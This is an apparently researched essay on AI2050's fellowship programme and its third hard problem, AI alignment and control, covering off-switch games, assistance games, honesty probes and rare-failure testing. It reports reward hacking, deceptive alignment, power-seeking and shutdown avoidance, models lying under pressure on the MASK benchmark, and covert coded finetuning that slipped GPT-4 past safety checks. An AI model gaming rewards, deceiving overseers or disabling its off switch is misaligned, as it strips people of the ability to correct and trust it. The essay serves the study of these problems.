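# AI2050's third hard problem: aligning and controlling increasingly capable AI

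## What does AI2050's third hard problem ask for, and how is work on it funded?

AI2050 is a philanthropic fellowship programme that pays researchers to work on problems people would have to solve for artificial intelligence to turn out well. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation that runs the programme, imagines that it is 2050 and AI has been hugely beneficial to society, then asks which problems people solved along the way. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and James Manyika, a senior vice president there, conceived and co-chair the programme. Eric and Wendy Schmidt committed $125 million to it over five years, according to *Schmidt Futures Launches AI2050 to Protect Our Human Future* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the Berkeley research group of Stuart Russell, who was among the first fellows. Schmidt Futures, an earlier organisation for the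 couple's giving, ran the programme before Schmidt Sciences.

AI2050 has a working list of ten "hard problems", which Manyika compiled from earlier initiatives and many conversations with researchers. The first version came out with the programme's launch in February 2022, and the latest dates from June 2023. The problems range from scientific breakthroughs to the future of work and the meaning of being human, and each is phrased as something people could look back on in 2050 as done. The third is about keeping powerful AI safe and under human control.

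### The wording of item 3

Manyika's *Working List of Hard Problems in AI* sets the goal of having "solved challenges of safety and control, human alignment and compatibility" for "increasingly powerful and capable AI and eventually AGI". AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Control is people's ability to oversee, correct and stop an AI system, whatever it is trying to do. Alignment means making the system pursue what people intend. Each reduces the need for the other, because people seldom need to stop a system with the right aims, and a system they can reliably stop does less damage if its aims are wrong.

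Manyika gives examples without explaining most of them. In plain terms they are:

- Tool use and connections to physical systems. An AI that can run code, move money or steer a robot can do harm that a program confined to answering questions cannot.
- Multi-agent systems. Several AI systems acting on one another may produce results that none of them would produce alone.
- Goal misspecification, drift and corruption. The objective that people wrote down may differ from the one they meant, it may shift as the system goes on learning, or someone may tamper with it.
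- Self-improving and self-rewriting systems. A system that alters itself may lose the properties for which people tested it.
- Gain-of-function and catastrophic risks. "Gain of function" comes from virology, where it means giving an organism a new ability. Here it presumably means new and dangerous abilities in an AI, and catastrophic risks are harms on the scale of a whole society.
- Provably beneficial systems. This is Russell's aim of AI whose good behaviour towards people follows from a mathematical proof under stated assumptions.
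- Human-machine cooperation. People and machines have to work towards a shared end, which requires each to form some idea of what the other is doing.
- Normativity and plasticity. Schmidt Sciences, describing the work of the legal scholar and fellow Gillian Hadfield, explains normativity as the practice of sorting behaviour into "ok" and "not ok" and getting people to choose the "ok" kind. Plasticity probably refers to the way values change, as a child's idea of good and evil changes with age.

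The examples include alignment itself, and they mix dangers with proposed remedies. A fellow could work on item 3 by proving theorems, studying how societies make rules, or testing robots.

### What "solve" means here

In a note above the list, Manyika defines "solve" broadly. It can mean solving a problem outright, making "dramatic advances" on it, or making enough progress to "stay significantly ahead" of it as AI advances and people find new ways to use and misuse it.

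An outright solution to item 3 is hard even to picture, since it would have to hold for systems that nobody has yet built. The definition also accepts dramatic advances or staying ahead of the problem, but researchers could achieve the first without the second. They might get much better at reading the internal workings of a neural network and still fall behind, because the networks grew more complicated faster than the methods improved. That would meet the literal definition of solving the problem, but I doubt anyone looking back on a resulting accident would agree that it had been solved, so staying ahead seems the better test for a problem about safety.

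But staying ahead requires continued work, because an oversight method that is sufficient for one generation of models can fail for the next. Item 3 could therefore go from solved to unsolved. Manyika doesn't name a benchmark, a tolerable failure rate or an interim date for checking progress, and he doesn't specify how far ahead counts as "significantly".

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, a literature review by Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024), raises a similar worry. It is the only long commentary on the list and covers research up to January 2023. Leech and colleagues ask whether the ten problems are "wicked", a term the planning theorists Rittel and Webber coined for inherently unsolvable social problems. They consider Hard Problem 3 one of the better candidates because it directly involves human values, it has no stopping rule, and nobody can test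 a purported solution. They hope that sharper versions of the problems will turn out to be tractable.

The review contains one such version, intent alignment, which is the goal of building a system that is at least trying to do what its user intends. Whether a system meets that standard is a factual question, even if it's hard to settle, and people with different values could agree on the answer. Whose intentions should count is a separate question that experiments can't answer.

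The review's wording of item 3 is nearly the same as the June 2023 list's. It has "alignment" where Manyika has "human alignment", and the singular "challenge" where he has the plural, but neither difference seems to change the meaning. The review's acknowledgments credit Schmidt and Manyika with the original list and disclose that a grant from the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation paid for part of the work, but they do not name AI2050 as the funder. Because the money still came from the Schmidts, the review is better read as a sympathetic elaboration of the list than as an independent assessment.

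### Competent systems with the wrong goals

Item 2 on the list is also about safety, and Manyika's examples for it include reliability, bias, privacy, security and explainability. Leech and colleagues distinguish the two problems by competence. Hard Problem 2 concerns harm from systems that are bad at their task, such as a car that misses a pedestrian in fog, while Hard Problem 3 concerns systems that are good at pursuing a goal people do not endorse. The difference matters because greater capability tends to fix incompetence but makes a system more effective at pursuing a wrong goal.

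Their best illustration is a robot hand that OpenAI trained in 2017 to grasp a ball, using feedback from people who watched from a fixed viewpoint. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it seemed to be holding the ball, which was easier to learn than a real grasp. This happened without any malfunction, because the training rewarded what the viewers approved of and they could not see the difference.

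Researchers call it specification gaming, or reward hacking, when an AI system scores well on its stated objective while defeating the objective's purpose. People do it too. When Britain's National Health Service required hospitals to see every emergency patient within four hours of arrival, ambulances waited outside for hours so that the clock would not start.

The obvious fix is to add whatever the specification left out. A second camera would probably have been enough for the ball. Leech and colleagues think that for broader tasks such fixes will never be complete, because human preferences are too numerous and context-dependent to write down in full, and an optimiser will find whatever gap remains. They conclude that part of a solution is to detect flawed specifications and the behaviour that exploits them, and to find objectives that hold up better under optimisation.

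Systems may also develop goals that nobody specified, such as gaining resources or avoiding being switched off or retrained, because these help with almost any aim. Leech and colleagues cite a theorem in reinforcement learning (training by reward) suggesting that the best and near-best strategies seek power over their surroundings under fairly general conditions. A trained network need not be close to such a strategy, so the theorem gives a reason to look for power-seeking but doesn't predict that every system will show it. The review describes such behaviour as uncommon because most systems at the time could not plan well enough, not because any safeguard prevented it.

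They worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a system learns to recognise when people are monitoring it and hides its undesirable properties. They report only rudimentary examples, but the logic of the robot hand example also applies to a more capable learner. Training that penalises every visible fault equally favours systems without faults and systems whose faults do not show.

This is why the review raises concerns about human feedback, the dominant method of alignment. People reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. Training needs more judgments than people can supply, so developers train a second model to imitate the judges and do most of the scoring. The method selects for systems that appear safe during training. Harsher penalties for deception may only select for systems that wait longer to deceive and are harder to detect. People also cannot score some outputs at all, such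 as a translation into a language they do not speak or a mathematical proof thousands of pages long.

Several remedies in the review use AI for part of the work. Jan Leike, who then led alignment at OpenAI, proposed delegating some alignment research to machines, and Paul Christiano proposed an AI interpreter that would report what another system internally represents. Another group had language models judge the outputs of other language models, which sped up the work more than tenfold. All of these help with the shortage of human judgment, but people then need a reason to trust the judging system, which is the original problem again, perhaps in an easier form.

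Leech and colleagues do not sharply separate Hard Problems 2 and 3. They concede that alignment is in one sense a robustness problem, since a system has to keep the right goals in new situations. They discuss interpretability, the study of what a trained network's internal workings represent and do, under Hard Problem 2, although it is an obvious way to look for hidden goals. AI2050 has also had trouble sorting its fellows between the two problems.

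### Who gets the money

AI2050 selects fellows through a closed nomination process, so researchers cannot apply. Senior fellowships go to established researchers, and early-career fellowships go to postdocs and academics without tenure. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* lists five senior and fifteen early-career places as the usual yearly number, but every cohort since the first has been larger. Schmidt Futures' *Fifteen Early Career Fellows Selected to Solve Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) announced the first early-career awards, worth up to $300,000 each over two years. Awards now run for three years, and fellows can get extra money for collaborations and computing.

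Schmidt Futures reported a funding total for the 2023 senior fellows, and Schmidt Sciences (2024) reported one for the entire next cohort. The later figures come from *Schmidt Sciences Awards Early Career Fellowships to Michael Albergo, Melanie Weber* (Manning, 2025) and *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows* (Kohlhaas, 2026).

| Cohort | Senior | Early career | Announced sum | Fellows found with the "Alignment" label |
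|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5 | 15 | up to $4m, early career only | 1 |
| 2023 | 7 | 19 | up to $7m, senior only | 4 |
| 2024 | 5 | 20 | up to $12m | 2 |
| 2025 | 7 | 21 | more than $18m | 1 |
| 2026 | 6 | 22 | up to $16m | not counted |

That makes 127 fellows and about $57 million. The total leaves out the senior fellows of 2022 and the early-career fellows of 2023. If they received the same amounts as their counterparts in the neighbouring year, the total rises to about $68 million, just over half of the $125 million. The announcements do not account for the rest.

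The last column needs more caution. Schmidt Sciences files each fellow under one hard problem, with a short label, and in its profile of Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a 2022 fellow at MIT, it equates "Alignment" with Hard Problem 3. It gives the same label to Gillian Hadfield, Dan Hendrycks, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Jacob Steinhardt from 2023, Roger Grosse from 2024 and Natasha Jaques from 2025. It filed Yejin Choi, a 2024 senior fellow, under the full wording of item 3. These eight fellows are a minimum, because the count covers only ten of the 127 profiles and none from 2026. Most of the ten profiles are of people well known for work on alignment, so the count can't be used to estimate what share of the programme goes to item 3.

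The labels are also rough. Schmidt Sciences listed Grosse under the wording of item 2 in November 2025 and under "Alignment" by September 2026. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety institute FAR.AI, has the label "Assurance", the review's name for Hard Problem 2. Sheila McIlraith, who researches human-compatible AI, has "Capabilities". Two projects in the 2026 cohort match Manyika's examples for item 3, whatever their labels. ELLIS, a European network of AI laboratories, describes one on misplaced trust between AI agents, and Kohlhaas describes one on steering robots away from unsafe behaviour.

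AI2050 is not the only source of such funding, or the largest. Schmidt Sciences announced $10 million for AI safety research in February 2025, separately from the fellowships. The British government's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, which has 60 funded projects, including one by economists at Yale and MIT who apply the theory of incentives to controlling AI. MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)*, a biography of its former head of strategy, puts the project at £30 million. AI2050's awards since 2024 average a little under $600,000 a fellow. At that average, the eight fellows with the label would account for less than $5 million, though the true figure is surely higher. It would take about eighteen such fellows to match Schmidt Sciences' $10 million, and the Alignment Project is at least three times as large as that.

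The Schmidts made their five-year commitment in February 2022, so it ends in early 2027. The October 2026 fellows have funding for three years, well past that point. Neither the programme's own description nor Kohlhaas's report on the new cohort mentions a renewal.

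## Can a machine that is unsure of our goals be kept under control?

AI researchers have usually given a machine a fixed objective and built it to pursue that as well as it can. Stuart Russell thinks this causes the control problem, because such a machine has a reason to resist correction whatever its objective is. In his example, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

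In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), Russell compared giving a machine an objective to King Midas's wish, which came true exactly as he had worded it. A machine with the objective of preventing climate change might get rid of the people who cause it. Russell proposes building machines that act in people's interests while remaining explicitly uncertain what those interests are. For such a machine, a person reaching for the off switch is evidence that it was about to do something wrong.

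### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave this idea a mathematical form, which researchers now call an assistance game. At each step, a human and a robot both see the state of the world, s, and choose actions, a_H and a_R. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value of θ and learns more by watching what the human does. A solution is a pair of strategies that makes the expected total reward as large as possible.

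The shared reward keeps the robot from copying human desires. A robot that watches someone in the morning should learn that the person wants coffee, but it shouldn't want coffee itself. The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52, a person acting alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that initially considered all values of θ equally likely would infer only that θ is above 0.5, estimate it at 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, those two items are worth 0.04 less, but a robot that understands the hint makes 50 of each, worth 50.

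A robot that assumes people never give such hints can remain unsure of their goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that if every action suited to the person's true goal would suit some other goal equally well, the robot's confidence in the true goal is capped below certainty, even if the person acts flawlessly. The paper's remedy is for the person to choose actions that teach the robot the goal and for the robot to interpret them as teaching.

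### Why it pays to defer

The same four researchers applied the idea to the simplest case of control. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues consider a robot with one possible action, worth U to the person. The person knows U and the robot doesn't. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the person, which is worth the average of U over the robot's beliefs, E[U].
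- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. A rational person allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)].

Waiting is never worse than the alternatives. max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

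Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The difference of 4 is the expected harm the person prevents.

The result depends on the robot treating the person's choice as information. If it regarded a press of the switch as a random event with a probability of one half, waiting would be worth half of 2, or 1, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

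People also make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e, or 6 − 10e. That is more than 2 only when e is below 0.4, so the robot in this example should wait for the person's decision if the person is wrong less than 40% of the time. The introduction to an interview with Hadfield-Menell in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* series wrongly describes the only solution to the game as convincing the AI that the person is perfectly rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that only for a robot that is already certain what the person wants.

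### Certainty, wrong models and private information

The more certain the machine is, the less reason it has to defer. Let p be the probability that the action is good, and suppose p is at least one half. Acting is then worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e, so waiting is better only if the person's error rate, e, is less than 1 − p. The machine therefore defers only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. At p = 0.6 the person's error rate must be below 40%, but at p = 0.99 it must be below 1%. A capable system that had observed people for years might often be that confident, and few people are wrong less than 1% of the time.

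Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this and think it is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. Overriding a person does more good than harm if the machine's confidence is justified, so the danger is unjustified confidence. Designers can't fix that by adding extra doubt, because a machine more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful. In the paper's simulations, this loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions available. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off, in which a robot can be too certain to defer or too uncertain to be useful.

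This is a good reply if the aim is the best outcome on average. But item 3 requires control whatever a system is trying to do, and here control lasts only while the machine is unsure of our goals. The paper also assumes that the machine can learn about U only from the person's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

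A machine can also be uncertain about the wrong things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017; CIRL is the original abbreviation for assistance games) gives an example in which θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. In one case in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. It is still unsure about θ, but both values it calculates, 2 and 54, are more than 1, so nothing the person does can change its choice. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, and the loss of 50 in those cases averages to 2.5 over all cases. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the person should expect a loss whatever orders they give.

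Adding an off switch doesn't help, since the faulty robot expects to do better by ignoring it. Carey gets a better result by hard-coding the robot to obey a shutdown order. The person can then order the safe action first and shutdown second. A working robot obeys the first order and earns 1, while a faulty one ignores it but has to obey the second, so the average is 0.9. The protection fails if the robot can find a route around the point where the switch works.

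The off-switch theorem still holds, because it assumes that the machine's beliefs are correct. Milli and colleagues had proposed a further safeguard, in which the machine follows orders for a while and checks whether its model of the person predicts them. Carey replies that each such check catches some kinds of error but leaves the machine uncorrectable if it has other kinds. This objection seems to me the most damaging, because people want an off switch for when everything else has failed, including the programming, and the theorem applies only when the programming is right.

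The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the machine does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption, and Russell is one of the co-authors. In their example an assistant has some code for deleting a person's files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

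| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person must decide based only on the version. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth +2, so the person agrees, and the overall average is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The best policy for the assistant therefore sometimes involves acting without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational.

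If the assistant said which kind of code it has, the person could decide correctly every time, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, the person can have the final say without reducing the average payoff. Partial communication is less reliable and can even make the best assistant defer less often, as can giving the person more information. A system that has read far more than its user could take in will be able to communicate only part of what it has observed most of the time.

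### Hadfield-Menell's fellowship and GOOD

The off-switch paper is older than AI2050, whose contribution to this line of work began with Dylan Hadfield-Menell's 2022 early-career fellowship, labelled "Alignment". Schmidt Sciences describes a plan to build systems that "adapt the support of the reward distribution", meaning the set of goals the machine considers possible. The plan is closely related to Carey's objection, because a machine can't learn a goal that it has ruled out from the start.

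*Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) presents GOOD (Goals from Open-Ended Dialogue), a product of the fellowship designed for cases where nobody can list the possible goals in advance. A shopper might begin with "buy cake ingredients", then ask for a vanilla cake for 12, then mention avoiding dairy. After each exchange, GOOD has a language model propose lists of goals and drop those that no longer fit.

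GOOD then estimates which lists are likely. In one version, the language model picks the best list. In the other, the model compares pairs of lists and picks the one that better matches the conversation, and GOOD uses the results to estimate each list's win rate. GOOD acts on a list only if its estimated win rate is at least 85% and the estimate's variance is at most 0.02. Otherwise, it can continue the conversation. The win rate measures how often a language model prefers the list to others, not the probability that the list is right.

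Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, with ten customer profiles, and on a simulated household robot, with four. A language model played the customers. The baseline was an agent that saw the whole conversation but kept no list of goals. Both human raters and a language model scored the results, as percentages of the maximum:

| Test and judge | Baseline | GOOD, pairwise comparison | GOOD, simple choice |
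|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries, human raters | 65.1 | 74.8 | 76.8 |
| Groceries, language model | 76.2 | 81.6 | 83.8 |
| Robot, human raters | 43.8 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Robot, language model | 29.1 | 75.9 | 48.1 |

GOOD won every comparison in the table, but its largest advantage on the robot tasks was 47 points when judged by the language model and 20 when judged by people. It was also slower, taking about 14 minutes per robot task with pairwise comparison, compared with 4 for the baseline using the same underlying model. With a stronger model, o4-mini, the simpler version of GOOD only matched the baseline on groceries (78.3% for both), while the version with pairwise comparison still beat it (82.7%).

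Schmidt Sciences' *Humility by Design* credits Hadfield-Menell with having "proved" that AI systems can track uncertainty about people's goals "by simply pausing to ask clarifying questions". That overstates the result. The GOOD paper contains experiments with simulated customers and no proof about GOOD. The baseline could ask questions too, but it often asked too many, repeated itself and got stuck. The comparison is therefore useful evidence for keeping an explicit list of goals, but not for simply asking questions. The experiments didn't include an off switch, so they don't show whether GOOD would accept being stopped.

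An AI2050 grant supported Ma and Hadfield-Menell's work, according to the paper's acknowledgments. Hadfield-Menell told Schmidt Sciences that the grant paid for graduate students and computing.

### Scaling up in Minecraft

Until recently, assistance games were toy problems with perhaps a dozen possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses the building game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build one of more than 10^400 possible houses without seeing the plan. A correct block earns a point and a wrong one loses a point.

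A standard reinforcement-learning method, PPO, failed at this. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and it lost points for them, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the player's next moves and the rewards, and a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses those predictions to plan.

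The researchers first tested AssistanceZero with a simulated player. Alone, the player finished 70.8% of a house using 200 building actions. With AssistanceZero, the player used 158 actions and the pair finished 79.8%. AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, compared with 7.2% for the best PPO assistant. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. It learned from correction too. After it built some walls too high, a player broke one of the extra blocks and it removed the rest.

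This is good evidence that researchers can solve assistance games far larger than the early ones. It is weaker evidence about control, because the assistant had no off switch to disable and the designers knew exactly how to score a house. AI2050's role in the paper is unconfirmed. Russell is a co-author, but Schmidt Sciences doesn't list the paper among the products of his fellowship. The newest entries on that list are from 2024, so the omission may mean little.

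### Russell's bet against deep learning

Russell's own 2022 senior fellowship was for a different project, which AI2050 filed under Hard Problem 1, "Capabilities". That problem concerns more capable and general AI that is also safe. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Stuart Russell* page, the project explores probabilistic programming as a route to "provably safe general-purpose AI". In probabilistic programming, people write a model of an uncertain situation as a program, and the machine infers the likely causes of what it observes. For instance, a program might describe how earthquakes and explosions shake the ground, then infer from seismometer readings which of them occurred. People can read the program to see its assumptions. The project would combine this with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification.

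In a 2023 interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* series, Russell said he hoped to "redirect efforts away from the gargantuan and completely mysterious systems" of the big technology firms. The five papers on his fellow page only partly match that aim. One concerns inference with probabilistic programs, and another uses diffusion, a deep-learning technique, to generate programs. Two more deal with reinforcement-learning theory and with how much agents must know about one another to coordinate. None of the titles mentions formal verification, and Russell's named partners on the project, Sanjit Seshia and Alvin Cheung, did not co-author any of the five papers.

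The fifth paper, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), studies the kind of system that Russell wanted to replace. It examines whether the neural network in the chess program Leela Chess Zero considers future moves or relies on rules of thumb. The researchers tested the network that proposes moves, without the usual search program, on puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead.

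Researchers found three kinds of evidence that the chess network Leela had learned to look ahead without anyone programming it to. First, altering the network's internal values on the squares of future moves had an unusually strong effect on its choice of move. Second, some components carried information between the squares of earlier and later moves. Third, a probe, a small model trained to read the network's internal values, predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela found a single best line.

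Later studies complicated this. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network could process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, though the extent varied greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that habits learned in training can override look-ahead. Finding a planning mechanism inside a network therefore doesn't show that it will determine the network's behavior, which matters if people hope to judge a system's safety by inspecting it.

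Russell doubts that AI systems can be made safe after they are built. In the 2024 talk he compared this to trying to make the contents of an alien spaceship safe for humanity after it has landed on Earth. Language models especially worry him because they learn by imitating people, and may pick up human goals and pursue them for themselves. He wants AI that is "safe by construction", built from parts that engineers understand, as nuclear power plants and aircraft are. Computers could then block any software that didn't come with a proof of safety.

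Russell concedes that "safe" is too vague to prove in general. He would start with specific prohibitions, such as banning AI systems from copying themselves without permission or breaking into other computers. That makes the proofs more plausible, but Carey's problem remains, because proving that a program matches its specification doesn't show that the specification matches what people want.

The practical objection to Russell is that the strongest AI systems, as of December 2026, are still large neural networks. He said himself in 2024 that nobody should yet throw away ChatGPT or Gemini for an assistance-game system. Russell answers that an industry can choose the wrong technology. He imagines aviation companies breeding ever larger birds to carry passengers, then complaining when the regulator asks for proof that the birds won't eat the passengers.

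That is a fair point about safety, but it doesn't give us a competitive alternative to deep learning. Even the practical work on assistance games depends on deep learning. AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict what the player will do, and GOOD uses language models to propose goals, rank them and choose actions. The theorems about deference assume that these steps work correctly, which nobody has proved.

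## What have fellows learned about inspecting AI systems and showing they are safe?

Several fellows with the "Alignment" label work on the large neural networks that companies already build. They look for ways to see what happens inside a network, or to test it thoroughly enough to rely on it. A developer would need some of each for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

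### Finding honesty inside a network

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, became an early-career fellow in 2023. Schmidt Sciences says his project develops representation engineering. In this approach, researchers find the pattern of activity in a network that represents a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which Hendrycks co-authored, sets out the method. His fellow page lists no papers, so the programme is clearly linked to the method but not to any particular result.

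A language model turns each word, or part of a word, into a long list of numbers at every layer of the network. To find the pattern for honesty, the researchers:

1. Take ordinary instructions and responses, and give each to the model twice, once with a prompt that calls for honesty and once with a contrasting prompt.
2. Record the network's numbers at each word of the response, in both versions.
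3. Subtract one version from the other and find the direction that accounts for most of the differences.

Suppose a network represented each word with only two numbers. For one text they are (5, 2) with the honest prompt and (1, 2) with the dishonest one. For another they are (3, 7) and (−1, 7). Both differences are (4, 0). The second number depends on the subject of the text, so it cancels out, and the direction for honesty lies along the first number. Real networks have thousands of numbers per word and the differences are noisy, but Zou and colleagues found that 5 to 128 examples were typically enough.

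The researchers can then score new text by how far the network's numbers lie in that direction. They can also add or remove the direction while the network is writing. A score alone shows only a correlation. If adding or removing the direction changes the network's behaviour as expected, they have better evidence that the network uses it.

Their main result came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. Under standard scoring, which uses the probability the model assigns to the text of each answer, the largest Llama 2 chat model got 29.9% right. Reading its internal direction for truthfulness gave between 65.9% and 69.8%, depending on the examples used to find the direction. Zou and colleagues conclude that the model often gave a different answer from the one it internally represented as true. But much of the gain was available without looking inside the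 model. Asking the same model how truthful each answer was gave 59.2%. For the middle-sized model, asking gave 50.3% and reading the direction gave between 49.6% and 54.2%.

The experiments in changing behaviour are more impressive. Subtracting a direction for memorised text cut the share of famous quotations that a model completed word for word from 89.3% to as little as 37.9%, while its accuracy on the dates of historical events fell by only one percentage point. Another experiment made a model more sensitive to harmful instructions. Under an automated attack on its safety training, the share of harmful requests it refused rose from 16% to 83%, while the share of harmless requests it followed fell from 98% to 92%. Hendrycks told Schmidt Sciences that such patterns could trigger "circuit breakers", which would stop a model as soon as a harmful pattern became active. Developers would then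 not have to train the model against every known trick.

TruthfulQA doesn't distinguish lying from ignorance, because more knowledge also raises a model's score. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), again including Hendrycks, tried to measure lying directly in *The MASK Benchmark*. They gave a model a reason to say something false, such as a request for a press statement that would read better with a false figure. Then they asked it about the same fact three times in a neutral way to establish what it believed. A statement that contradicted the belief counted as a lie, whether or not the belief was true. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which also uses MASK, lists six kinds of pressure, including requests to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods.

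Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on about 1,500 examples. None of the leading models they charted was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% and Grok 2 in 63%, and many of the remaining responses were evasive. Models trained with more computing power knew more facts (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). These models date from early 2025 or before, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current ones. The gap between knowledge and honesty matters more, because it means developers can't count on larger models to become honest by themselves. Representation engineering improved honesty on MASK, but only partially.

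Both the method and the benchmark rely on researchers knowing when a model is being honest. MASK treats a model's answer to a neutral question as its belief, so a model that told the same lie with and without pressure would pass as honest. The method relies on contrasting prompts, but a model that lies because a prompt asked it to is following instructions, and its internal pattern may differ from that of a model deceiving its own developers. Success with instructed lies is therefore only weak evidence about deceptive alignment, the problem that worried Leech and colleagues most.

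### AI systems that investigate other AI systems

Hendrycks's method also requires someone to think of a concept before looking for it. Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley, another early-career fellow from 2023, wants AI systems to do the searching. Schmidt Sciences says his project would use language models to investigate the most advanced models and report possible failures before release. Steinhardt is also chief executive of Transluce, a laboratory that builds public tools for understanding and debugging AI. His fellowship's list of products includes only the paper *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), by Halawi, Wei and colleagues, including Steinhardt, and no Transluce work.

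In that paper, Halawi, Wei and colleagues used fine-tuning, which some companies offer to customers, to train GPT-4 further on a smaller set of examples. Each example looked harmless, but together they taught the model to answer harmful requests written in a code. The fine-tuned model acted on harmful instructions 99% of the time. Inspecting the training data, running standard safety tests and filtering the model's inputs and outputs all failed to reveal the problem. An AI investigator that questioned the model in plain English could easily have missed it too.

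The investigator may also be mistaken, or have the wrong goals itself. Steinhardt's plan therefore includes ways to verify explanations "that do not require trusting the AI systems themselves", in the words of Schmidt Sciences. Verifying that a model behaves dangerously is much easier than verifying that it doesn't. If an investigator reports that a certain prompt makes a model explain how to build a weapon, a person can check by running the prompt. If it reports finding no dangerous behaviour, there is no prompt to run, so the report is only as reliable as the investigator's search.

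### How many tests would be enough?

Safety cases depend on evidence that a system is safe. Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who also works on Anthropic's alignment team, received a senior fellowship in 2024 to make such cases possible. He plans to develop methods for identifying what a stage of training changed in a model, and for finding the probability of rare behaviours, or at least an upper limit on it. The University of Toronto's *Roger Grosse and Florian Shkurti awarded fellowships from Schmidt Sciences* describes the first aim as detecting unintended consequences of training. GPT-4's secret code is an extreme example of a change that developers would want to detect. Schmidt Sciences' page for Grosse lists no papers from the project.

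The obvious way to put an upper limit on the probability of a rare failure is to run many tests and count the failures. If a model fails with probability p on each use, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n tests without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that bound allows in a billion uses |
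|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The true rate might be zero, but the tests can't show that. At one minute per test, 3 million tests would take 5.7 years of computing time, which a company could spread over many machines. Three billion would take 5,700 years. Even one failure in a billion uses might be too many if the failure is, for example, a model carrying out a harmful plan.

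In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared, on small language models, two approaches to estimating such probabilities with far fewer tests.

One is importance sampling, in which researchers search for inputs that cause the failure, test those far more often than they would normally occur, and then adjust the measured failure rate to account for the extra tests. Suppose a model fails half the time when a certain word appears, and the word appears in one input in a million. The true failure rate is 1 in 2 million, so 10,000 ordinary tests would almost certainly find no failures. If the researchers put the word in half of the 10,000 inputs, they should see about 2,500 failures. They have made the word 500,000 times more common, so they divide the observed rate of 25% by 500,000 and get 1 in 2 million. This works because they found the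 word. If the search misses another word that also causes failures, the estimate will be too low.

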